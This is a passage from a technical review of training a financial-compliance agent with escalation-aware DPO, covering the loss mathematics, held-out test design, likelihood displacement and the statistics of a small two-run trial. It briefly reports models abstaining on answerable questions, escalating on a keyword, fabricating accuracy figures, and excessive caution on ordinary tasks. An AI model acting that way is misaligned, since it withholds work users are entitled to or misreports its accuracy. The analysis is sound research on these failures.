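Template labels also affect what the agent can learn from the pairs. If every request containing the word "guarantee" has an escalation label, the agent can satisfy those pairs by escalating whenever it sees the word, without estimating its chance of being right. It could also learn the topic and recognise a demand for a guarantee in any wording, which may be all the firm wants for such demands. But learning phrases or topics would not help the agent with a difficult question that none of the five templates covers.

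Models can respond to superficial cues when they abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models often chose "Unknown" for questions that had an answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate at which models chose that option by at most 6.2 percentage points. The replacement words don't express uncertainty, so something else must have caused much of this behaviour. The models were not trained on escalation pairs, but the result shows that counting abstentions is not enough to determine why a model abstained.

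Sarkar's evaluation could not separate these explanations, because its test requests came from the same set of templates. A better test would train the agent on four of the five kinds of escalation request and test it on the fifth, leaving out each kind in turn. It would also include new wordings, harmless uses of familiar words, and ordinary questions on which the experimenters had measured the agent's accuracy. The table shows what an agent should do if it had learned only a phrase, only a topic, or to judge its own chance of being right.

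| Test request | Learned a phrase | Learned a topic | Learned to judge its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May a firm guarantee a return?", which the agent usually gets right | Escalates | Answers | Answers |
| "Promise me I will get back more than I put in" | Answers | Escalates | Escalates if it is likely to be wrong |
| A kind of request left out of training, which the agent usually gets wrong | Answers | Answers | Escalates |
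| An ordinary definition that the agent usually gets wrong | Answers | Answers | Escalates |

The experimenters would need to give the agent the same requests before training, since it may already escalate some of them. They would also need to include ordinary questions that it usually gets right. If escalations rose equally on easy and difficult questions, the agent would only have become more cautious.

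Results from related tasks suggest that the test would be hard to pass. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about facts that change over time, and found that the ability did not carry over easily to other kinds of question. DiSorbo and Ju had more success with a model they taught to calculate the costs. It chose correctly on film recommendations, which they had left out of training, but its prompts contained the accuracy hint. Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to about 84%, and the model made up accuracy figures. It had learned to apply the cost rule to a number in the prompt, which is easier than estimating the number.

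### Changing only the pairs

An agent that passes the held-out test might have improved because of some part of its training other than the pairs. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, made it easier to credit an effect to the pairs by keeping the standard DPO loss and changing only the pairs. They wanted models to ignore misleading hints, such as a wrong answer key, without ignoring useful ones.

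Each question had four versions: one with no hint, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with an irrelevant remark. The training pairs came from questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the misleading hint. Each pair consisted of one right and one wrong response to such a question, and the same pair was used with all four versions. Each version made up a quarter of the training data.

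For comparison, they trained another copy of the model only on the versions with misleading hints. Both copies had the same loss, number of training steps, random seed and adapter settings. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training changes while the original model stays fixed. The accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 test questions were:

| | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant remark |
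|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Misleading-hint pairs only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| All four kinds of pair | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

The two trained copies did equally well with misleading hints, so testing only with those hints would have shown no difference between them. But the copy trained only on misleading hints lost 22 points when the hint was correct. One-sided escalation pairs could similarly make an agent escalate questions it should answer, and escalation recall would not show this.

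The effect was much smaller for the other model, Qwen3-4B. Training only on misleading hints lowered its accuracy with correct hints from 98.1% to 95.4%, while training on all four versions left it at 98.1%. Matching mattered more for this model. When Sun and colleagues replaced the matched pairs with unmatched and random ones, its accuracy with misleading hints was 72.7%, compared with 80.7% for the full method.

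The comparison has two weaknesses. Sun and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The copy trained only on misleading hints also had fewer distinct pairs for the same number of steps, so it presumably saw each one more often. The number of pairs can greatly affect the results. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used DPO to teach agents to follow policies and tested them under an attack absent from training. The share of runs with a violation fell from 29.5% without preference pairs to 17.3% with 28 pairs and 6.2% with 73, then rose to 9.2% with 113. These figures also come from a single seed.

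Applying this design to escalation requires the preferred response to change with the request, whereas in Sun and colleagues' pairs the right answer is always preferred. For the compliance agent, one request could be "May a firm guarantee a client 6% a year?" and its twin "Will the firm guarantee me 6% a year?" Both could use the same two responses, an explanation of the rules and an escalation, but the explanation should be preferred for the first request and the escalation for its twin. An agent that reacts only to the word "guarantee" would get one of them wrong. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also supports using such twins, reporting that paired answerable and unanswerable questions give a model clearer and more consistent training signals.

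An experiment could then train three copies of the agent on the same requests and responses, with the same loss and number of steps. The first copy would be trained to prefer the response that the labels mark as correct, the second to always prefer escalation, and the third to prefer a response picked at random from each pair. If only the first copy learned to separate new twins, neither extra training nor a general push towards escalation could explain the result. Sarkar used the same base model, 20 pairs and 30 training steps for both the answer-quality and the escalation-aware adapter in the second run, but did not train a copy on random preferences.

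## How the DPO loss changes the decision to escalate

Escalation-aware DPO, as Sarkar tested it, changes the training pairs but not the DPO loss. The loss has no term for escalation and is computed the same way for a pair about handing over a case as for a pair about the wording of a reply. The agent can therefore learn about escalating only from comparisons between two whole responses.

### The loss

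Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss for a prompt with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In simplified notation:

**loss = −log σ(M)**

**M = β × [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]**

- π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after the prompt.
- π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
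- β is a positive number that the developer sets. In the theory behind DPO, a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A response's implicit reward is β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The reward margin M is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

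Dividing M by β gives a quantity that is easier to relate to escalation:

**M/β = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))**

The ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) is the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. M/β is therefore the change in the logarithm of these odds since training began, and it does not show which response the model now favours.

Before the first training step, the model and its reference are identical, so M = 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The table gives the loss at larger margins and the weight σ(−M), which controls the size of the next update.

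| Margin M | Loss | Weight σ(−M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.04 | 0.673 | 0.490 |
| 0.22 | 0.589 | 0.445 |
| 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3.00 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Sarkar's escalation-aware adapter finished at an average margin of 0.04, and the largest margin Sarkar reports for any adapter is 0.22. The loss at the average margin equals the average loss only when all pairs have the same margin. When margins differ, the average loss is higher. For example, two pairs with margins of 0.40 and −0.32 have an average margin of 0.04 but an average loss of 0.689, compared with 0.673 for a single pair with a margin of 0.04.

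The weight comes from the gradient, which tells the training software how to change the model:

**gradient of the loss = −β × σ(−M) × [gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l)]**

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a pair gets more weight when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. But all implicit rewards start at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. At first, a request on which the agent nearly always gives the wrong reply therefore gets no more weight than one on which it wavers.

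At a margin of 0.04, the DPO loss still weights a pair's gradient at 98% of its starting value. If an adapter's training stops there, more steps on the same pairs would probably widen the margin.

Training software usually also reports an accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. It shows the direction of the change on each pair but not its size. If every pair had a margin of 0.001, accuracy would be 100% even though the loss had fallen only from 0.6931 to 0.6926. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish this accuracy from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy can be 0% even when the accuracy reported in training is 100%.

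### Training that leaves the decision unchanged

Suppose the compliance agent is handling the client who wants a guaranteed 6%. It has searched the rules and must now reply or escalate. Before training, it escalates with probability 0.20, so the odds of escalating are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and the log-odds are ln 0.25 = −1.39.

The example assumes that these are the agent's only two actions and that β is 0.1, since Sarkar does not state a value. It also assumes that the average margin on the training pairs carries over to this request, and that the whole change in log-odds falls on the choice of action. With a margin of 0.04:

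- change in log-odds = 0.04/0.1 = 0.4
- new log-odds = −1.39 + 0.4 = −0.99
- new odds = e^(−0.99) = 0.37
- new probability of escalating = 0.37/1.37 = 0.27

An agent that always takes its most likely action would reply to a request like this both before and after training. Its measured escalation recall on such requests would be zero both times, even though training had made escalation more likely.

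If actions were chosen at random in proportion to their probabilities, the change would show up over enough requests. Sarkar's agents used low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely action more strongly because it divides the log-odds by the temperature. At an invented temperature of 0.2, the probability of escalating would rise from 0.1% to 0.7%.

To make both actions equally likely, training has to raise the log-odds by 1.39, which takes a margin of about 0.14. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove the general rule. If c is the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss is at or below −log σ(βc). Here that is 0.626. The requirement depends heavily on where the agent starts:

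| Probability of escalating before training | After a margin of 0.04 | Margin needed for even odds | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.499 | 0.041 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The same training could therefore change the behaviour of an agent that was already close to escalating and have no visible effect on one that was not. The value of β matters just as much. If β were 0.01, a margin of 0.04 would be a shift of 4 in log-odds, raising the agent's probability of escalating from 0.20 to 0.93. If β were 0.5, the same margin would raise it only to 0.21. Readers therefore need both the margin and β to work out how much the agent's probabilities changed.

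Longer training does not always correct a wrong ranking. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and tracked the pairs each model ranked wrongly at the start. For Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs when the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

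The same could happen with escalation-aware pairs. An agent that already answers ordinary questions correctly ranks the pairs where answering is preferred from the start. An average margin of 0.04 could then come from a margin of 0.08 on those pairs and zero on the pairs where escalating is preferred. Reporting the two margins separately would show this.

### How little of the signal reaches the decision

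The worked example assigned the whole change to the choice of action, but the margin compares entire responses. The model produces a response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Its log-probability is therefore a sum over tokens, only a few of which name the tool that the agent will use.

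Suppose a handover has 40 tokens and a reply has 200, each including one token for the tool. If the change of 0.4 were spread evenly over all 240 tokens, the log-odds of escalating would rise by 2 × 0.4/240 = 0.0033, and the probability would rise from 0.2000 to 0.2005.

Assuming an even spread underestimates the effect on the decision, because training moves uncertain tokens more than nearly certain ones. For a token with probability p, training changes that token's own score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.8 for an escalation token with probability 0.20 and 0.01 for a word with probability 0.99. But two separately written responses contain many other uncertain words, which also account for part of the change in margin. If a quarter of the change fell on the decision, the probability of escalating would rise from 0.20 to 0.22.

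The decision could also move by more than 0.4 if the wording moved in the opposite direction. The margin alone doesn't show how far the decision moved, but a developer can check this directly by comparing the probability of calling the escalation tool at the point of decision before and after training.

Ranking whole responses can mislead for a related reason. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.5, the 40-token handover totals −20 and the 200-token reply totals −100. That particular handover is then far more probable than that particular reply, yet the agent may still answer 80% of the time, because the 80% is spread over thousands of differently worded replies. The thresholds in the table above therefore apply to the choice of tool, not to the probabilities of two complete texts. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that length lowers a response's probability, and they found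 that the pairs that were hardest to learn with DPO were substantially longer than the easy ones.

Pairs can also cancel each other out. Suppose an update raised the log-odds of escalating by 4 on every request. With β at 0.1, the margin would rise by 0.4 on pairs where escalating wins and fall by 0.4 on pairs where answering wins. In a set with equal numbers of each, the average margin would stay at zero and the average loss would rise from 0.693 to 0.713.

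Including both pairs that favour escalation and pairs that favour answering is meant to block this shortcut, but it also removes the easiest way to change the escalation rate. The model may need more than a few training steps to learn which requests to escalate. A preference for real citations, by contrast, is the same in every pair. This difference may be one reason why Sarkar's escalation-aware adapter ended with a smaller margin than the answer-quality adapter from the same run.

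### Responses the agent would not write

DPO raises and lowers the probability of particular texts, but a deployed agent writes its own. Rafailov and colleagues use pairs of responses generated by the reference model. When the responses come from elsewhere, they first train the reference model on the chosen ones to make it more likely to produce them.

Suppose a compliance officer writes the handover note for a training pair, and the agent gives that note a probability of e^(−60). Training raises this to e^(−50) and leaves the probability of the rejected reply unchanged. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.313, far lower than in any of Sarkar's trials. The agent would still almost never write that note. It might escalate more often in its own words if the increase was in the probability of the tool call, but it might only have learned the officer's phrasing.

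Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and had GPT-4 compare its responses to 500 prompts with those of another model. Early in training, Pythia's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once its weights had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A short run like Sarkar's probably stays in the early phase, where rankings and behaviour tend to improve together, but it changes both very little.

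### A wider margin with fewer escalations

M depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can grow while both responses become less likely. This cannot happen when an agent has only two possible actions, because their probabilities must sum to one, but most agents have more than two. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Escalate | Answer | Search again |
|---|---|---|---|
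| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After training | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The odds of escalating rather than answering have risen from 1/3 to 1/2, an increase of 0.41 in log-odds. With β at 0.1, this gives a margin of 0.04. Measured by the loss, the agent has improved as much as in the earlier example, but it escalates less often than before and now usually runs another search.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it with one-token responses to a single prompt, which was a statement the model could agree or disagree with. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, then used DPO to teach each model to prefer one word over another.

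In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This did little harm, because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" did more harm, because the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

The same problem appeared when Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The training lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusing differs from escalating, but in both cases the developer wants the model to hold back.

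Their analysis traces the effect to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, measured in the model's internal representations. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the effect to similar responses, and proposes shrinking the rejected response's reward in the loss so that the two responses compete less.

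A brief handover and a full reply are less alike than two versions of the same reply, which suggests that escalation pairs are at lower risk than answer-quality pairs. But the model could still represent two attempts similarly if they share several searches before they diverge. Computing the similarity score before training would identify the risky pairs.

In a test with the small model Pythia-410M, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the lost probability collecting on outputs in which the model was already confident. For an agent that usually answers, those outputs could well be other answers. Researchers have reported falling probabilities under DPO many times, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the theory behind them as still incomplete. The margin can be positive even when the probability of the chosen responses falls, but logging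 that probability separately would reveal the problem.

### How training on a reward would differ

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its best solution has a simple form:

**log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (reward gap)/β**

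The reward gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Under one of the scoring methods above, a bare escalation earns 1.00 and a cited reply 0.75, so the gap is 0.25. With β at 0.1, this gap would raise the log-odds of escalating by 2.5, and the agent would escalate with probability 0.75. A gap of only 0.10 would raise the log-odds by 1, and the probability would be 0.40. RLHF's best solution would then still favour the reply, because the gap would be too small to justify a larger move away from the reference model.

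DPO uses only which of the two responses is preferred, so a small reward gap has the same effect as a large one. If escalation is preferred in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

This matters for the cost rule. Suppose escalating is the better choice on two requests, but a wrong reply would cost ten times as much as the officer's time on one and only twice as much on the other. Both requests produce a pair in which escalation is preferred, and the loss does not reflect the difference in cost.

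Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if RLHF's best solution favours the chosen response in every pair. When the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly, DPO can lower its loss while the trained model still prefers that response, as happened with the agent that went from 0.20 to 0.27.

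They checked the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a standard preference data set. With β at 0.1, it failed for 45.5% of pairs. That figure comes from the probabilities of complete responses, whose log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7 before training. Much of this spread probably reflects length and wording, so the failure rate should not be read as how often the model would make the wrong choice between two actions.

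Yang and colleagues attribute the trap to a weakening gradient, an explanation that fits pairs with very large gaps. If the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected response by 47, the margin must reach 4.7 for even odds, and by then the weight σ(−M) has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.009. In the escalation example, the margin only has to reach 0.14, where the weight is still 0.465, so too few training steps would be a better explanation.

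They also deliberately weakened the reference model by training it on rejected responses, using 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then applied DPO to the rest and compared it with their own method, which adds a minimum margin to the loss. On AlpacaEval 2, a conversation test judged by another model, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while their method's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

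An agent that has learned to answer everything resembles such a reference model, so a required margin might help with escalation too. But Yang and colleagues measured conversation quality and did not test decisions to hand over a case.

The mix of pairs can also affect the result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats DPO as picking, from the rewards a model can represent, the one that best fits the comparisons, weighted by how often each occurs. If a small adapter cannot fit all the pairs at once, the most common kinds of request will then have the most influence on what it learns.

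### Doubtful labels

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) does change the loss, but it does so to reduce the influence of pairs whose preference labels are doubtful. This uncertainty is about which response is better, whereas the uncertainty in the cost rule is about whether the agent's answer is right.

The simplest version adds the chosen response's uncertainty to the margin inside the loss and subtracts the rejected response's. If these are 0.5 and 0.1, the loss behaves as though the margin were already 0.4, and the starting weight drops from 0.50 to 0.40. Equal uncertainties cancel out, even when both are high. The preferred version therefore multiplies each response's implicit reward by a factor based on its own uncertainty.

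The methods were tested on GPT-2 Medium, with a set of models to estimate uncertainty and a public dataset of human preferences. The reported overall performance was better than with standard DPO.

Experts may disagree about whether the compliance agent should escalate the request to check whether an advert meets the rules on risk warnings. If they do, the penalty could make the agent learn less from that pair. This would limit the harm from a bad label, but it would not teach the agent to escalate when experts disagree. To teach that, a developer would still need pairs in which escalating such a request is the chosen response.

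## The direct test and its null result

Sarkar tested escalation-aware DPO with REGLLM, a set of programs that run a compliance agent on test tasks, score its actions and log every step. The trial was small, and its stated purpose was more to demonstrate the testing method than to settle whether the training works. It compared the base model without an adapter to adapters trained on either escalation-aware pairs or answer-quality pairs.

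### The agent and the two runs

The agent works from four parts of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, which cover general principles for firms, conduct towards clients, internal controls and consumer credit. Sarkar's software splits them into separate provisions. The agent searches these provisions, and the scoring program checks its citations against the same list. An attempt should end when the agent answers or escalates.

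The language model was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. Sarkar trained only LoRA adapters, so a single rented GPU was enough.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Answer-quality | Answer-quality and escalation-aware |
| Training pairs per adapter | 10 | 20 |
| Training steps per adapter | 30 | 30 |
| Test tasks | 8 | The same 8 |

The second run included the escalation-aware adapter because the answer-quality adapter had seemed to reduce escalation in the first run. Both runs used the same code version, random seed and agent settings.

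### A single task at a time

The escalation recall of each version of the agent was:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| With the answer-quality adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| With the escalation-aware adapter | – | 0.50 |

Sarkar set the share of tasks that call for escalation at 25%, which is two tasks out of eight. The scores fit this count. With two tasks, recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In Run B the agent with the answer-quality adapter had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.67, which is what two correct escalations and one mistaken one would give. (Four correct and two mistaken escalations would give the same scores, but only if half of the tasks called for escalation.)

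Every change in the table therefore comes from one task. The agent should have escalated two tasks. In Run A, the base model escalated both, but with the answer-quality adapter it escalated only one. In Run B, the base model escalated one, and with the answer-quality adapter it escalated both. With the escalation-aware adapter, the agent again escalated one of the two.

The base model's other scores also fell by about one task between the runs. Its task success fell from 0.25 to 0.12, or from two tasks to one, and its citation validity fell from 0.50 to 0.38, which fits a drop from four tasks to three. The fall in task success may not be separate evidence, because the number of successes equals the number of correct escalations for the base model in both runs and for the answer-quality adapter in Run B. If a correct escalation counts as a success, the agent completed none of the six ordinary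 tasks in any of these three tests, and both measures counted only correct escalations.

A reader who saw only Run A would have concluded that training on answer quality teaches an agent to stop escalating, as Sarkar had suspected, and a reader who saw only Run B would have concluded the reverse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks after a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300.

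The change in the base model's scores is more informative than the reversal of the answer-quality adapter. The base model had no preference training in either run, so the difference in its scores must come from the testing. One answer-quality adapter was trained on 10 pairs and the other on 20, so part of the reversal could reflect a real difference between them, although Sarkar refers to "the same DPO adapter".

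### Why the same model scored differently

Sarkar suggests several possible causes but does not claim to know which was responsible. The two runs may have used slightly different package versions, because the set-up did not fix them. The GPU may also have done its calculations in a different order, since the settings that force a fixed order were off. In the list of limitations, Sarkar states more simply that only the GPU host differed between the runs, but this does not rule out a difference in packages.

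The order of a calculation matters because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which slightly changes the probability of the next token. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks.

Changing only the host does not always have this effect. *Recovering Off-Policy Supervision for Speculative Decoding* (2026), a study of ways to make language models generate text faster, reports that its tests gave identical results on different hosts with the same GPU model. Moving the same trained weights to another GPU model changed its main measure by between −1.66% and +0.77%. Sarkar does not say whether both runs used the same GPU model.

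Using the same seed does not prevent such differences either, because a seed fixes the random draws but not the arithmetic. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), every generation had a recorded seed, but the results were not exactly repeatable because the server handled up to eight requests at once.

A tiny difference between two runs of an agent can grow into a large one. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on the same 500 software repair tasks. Half of the configurations used a temperature of zero, at which a model should always pick its most likely token, but the runs still differed. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, after which one planned to search for a particular piece of code and the other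 planned to check the source code in general. The first agent searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

Runs of the compliance agent could diverge in the same way. If it searches for "guaranteed return" in one run and "risk warnings" in another, it reads different provisions, which may lead it to escalate in the first run and carry on in the second.

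Averages over many tasks hide how often this happens. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points between runs. But it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so five attempts would give mixed results on 37.4% of tasks. The average varied little between runs because, over so many tasks, gains on some mostly cancelled out losses on others.

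Random variation between runs averages out very little over two tasks. If it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 12 points on eight tasks and 24 points on two. This is only a rough guide because coding and compliance tasks differ, but it suggests that the base model's 12-point fall in task success is unremarkable.

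Suppose the agent escalates each of the two tasks with probability 0.75, whichever adapter it uses. Its recall would be 1.00 in 56% of tests, 0.50 in 38% and 0 in 6%, so two tests of the same agent would give different recall 54% of the time. An adapter with no effect would then produce the reversal, appearing to help in one run and harm in the other, about one time in seven.

### How far the adapters had moved

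The training figures suggest another reason for the null result. Before training, the DPO loss is ln 2 (about 0.693) and the margin is zero. The last column shows what the loss would be if every pair had the reported margin.

| Adapter | Reported loss | Reported margin | Loss implied by the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-quality, Run A | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Answer-quality, Run B | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
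| Escalation-aware, Run B | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

The escalation-aware adapter's loss was the same at the end of training as at the start, to two decimal places. Sarkar describes the adapters as having converged, meaning that further steps would barely reduce the loss. But a flat loss can also mean that training has hardly started, and a loss close to ln 2 suggests that this happened here.

The reported losses and margins are consistent with each other for Run A but not for Run B. A wide spread of margins across pairs could explain the mismatch, because it raises the average loss. For the escalation-aware adapter, the margins would need a standard deviation of at least 0.3 around their average of 0.04. If they were normally distributed, nearly half of the pairs would have negative margins, meaning the adapter had moved the wrong way on them. The accuracy reported during training would show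 whether this happened, but Sarkar gives it only for Run A, where it approached 1.0.

The two figures may also cover different parts of the run, since some training software reports the loss as an average over the whole run but the margin at the last step. If the loss fell steadily from 0.693, its average in Run B would be about 0.66 for the answer-quality adapter and 0.68 for the escalation-aware one, close to the reported values. In Run A, however, the average would be about 0.64, while the reported loss is 0.59. Whichever explanation is right, both figures show the escalation-aware adapter close to its starting point.

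The number of pairs probably also affected the margins. All the adapters trained for 30 steps, so if the batches were the same size, each of the 10 pairs in Run A was used twice as often as each of the 20 in Run B. This may be why the answer-quality adapter reached a margin of 0.22 in Run A and only 0.12 in Run B. The number of pairs cannot explain the gap between the two adapters in Run B, which had the same number of pairs and steps.

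The trial therefore provides little evidence about how escalation-aware pairs would affect a model that had learned from them. Continuing the training until the margin was clearly above zero on new pairs would be an easy first step, because the developer could check the margin without running the agent.

### What two escalation tasks can show

Even a well-trained adapter would have been hard to assess with this test. When an agent escalates one task out of two, its recall is 0.50, but its escalation rate over many similar tasks could be almost anything. A confidence interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result.

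The exact method, which statisticians call Clopper–Pearson, finds the lower end of a 95% interval by asking how low the true rate r could be before at least one escalation in two became too unlikely, with a probability of 2.5%:

**1 − (1 − r)² = 0.025, so r = 0.013**

The upper end is 0.987 by the same reasoning in reverse. The interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several ways of calculating such intervals. They simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy and counted how often each method's interval contained it. The usual method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages of large samples. Its 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The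 exact method erred the other way, with intervals wider than necessary. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For the two recall scores in Sarkar's trial, the four methods give:

| Method | 1 of 2 escalated | 2 of 2 escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (CLT) | −19% to 119% | 100% to 100% |
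| Exact | 1% to 99% | 16% to 100% |
| Wilson | 9% to 91% | 34% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 9% to 91% | 29% to 99% |

The usual method of calculating intervals gives a range that includes impossible rates for the recall of 0.50, and a range of zero width for the recall of 1.00. The other methods give intervals of different widths, but with each of them the intervals for the two scores overlap heavily. A recall of 1.00 in this test is therefore no evidence that an agent escalates more reliably than one with a recall of 0.50.

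Precision is almost as uncertain. The answer-quality adapter in Run B escalated three times, twice correctly, which gives a Bayesian interval of 19% to 93%.

No result from this test could have been statistically significant. In the most extreme case, the base model would have escalated neither task and the adapter both. If two escalations were distributed at random among the four attempts, both would come from the same version of the agent one time in three, well above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. With four escalation tasks for each version, the result would be significant if the base model escalated none and the adapter all four.

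The test could also easily have missed a useful adapter. If training raised the true chance of escalating from 0.50 to 0.75 on each task, measured recall in a test with two such tasks would stay the same 34% of the time and fall 14% of the time, so almost half of all trials would show no improvement.

The test detected no effect, but this doesn't show that the adapter has none. Showing that would require an interval for the difference narrow enough to exclude any change worth having. The escalation-aware adapter and the base model each escalated in one case out of two. For the difference between them, the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gives an interval from a fall of 61 percentage points to a rise of 61. The result does rule out an adapter that makes the agent escalate every such request, because the agent failed to escalate one.

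Sarkar mostly keeps to this reading. In the discussion, Sarkar says that the result does not refute DPO or escalation-aware pairs, and in the limitations does not treat either run as evidence of what the adapters do. But in the ethics statement, Sarkar claims the negative result shows that current training on answer quality is not enough for regulated work. The two runs do not support this claim, because in one of them recall rose with the answer-quality adapter.

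### How large a test would have to be

The required number of tasks depends on the size of the improvement that the researcher wants to detect. Let p₁ be the recall before training, p₂ the recall after it, and p̄ their average. For a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, a standard approximation for the number of escalation tasks per version of the agent is:

**n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²**

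For a rise from 0.50 to 0.75, the numerator is (1.342 + 0.556)², or 3.60, and the denominator is 0.0625. Dividing gives 57.6, so each version must be tested on 58 escalation tasks. If a quarter of the tasks call for escalation, the test set needs 58/0.25 = 232 tasks, 29 times as many as Sarkar used.

| Rise in recall | Escalation tasks per version | Test tasks at a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 388 | 1,552 |
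| 0.50 to 0.75 | 58 | 232 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 20 | 80 |

A researcher could reduce the total number of tasks from 232 to 116 by making half of them escalation tasks. Precision depends on how common escalation tasks are, so it would no longer be comparable with precision at a 25% share. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent wrongly escalates would be a better measure of excessive caution, because it does not depend on the proportion of escalation tasks.

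These figures are for two versions of the agent tested on different tasks. Both versions can instead be tested on the same tasks, and Bowyer and colleagues explain that comparing results task by task is more precise when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. If the adapter turned a quarter of the escalation tasks from failures into successes and none from successes into failures, about 30 tasks would be enough. If it turned 35% into successes and 10% into failures, the net improvement would be the same, but the test would need about 55 tasks. Sarkar's base model changed its behaviour on one of two tasks without any training, so a researcher should expect some successes to become failures and should not rely on 30 tasks being enough.

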